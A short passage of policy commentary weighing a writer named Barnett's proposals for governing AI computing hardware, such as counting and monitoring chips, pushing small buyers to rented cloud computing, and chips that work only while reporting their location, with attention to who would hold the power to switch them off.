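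Barnett's preparations are far milder than a halt, though he may understate the drawbacks of some of them. Counting chips and studying ways to monitor them would burden people little. Steering small buyers towards rented computing would make universities and start-ups more dependent on a few large cloud companies, some of which develop frontier AI themselves. A chip that works only while it reports its location would also let whoever controls the reporting system switch off other people's computers, so governments would need to decide who holds that power before requiring such chips.
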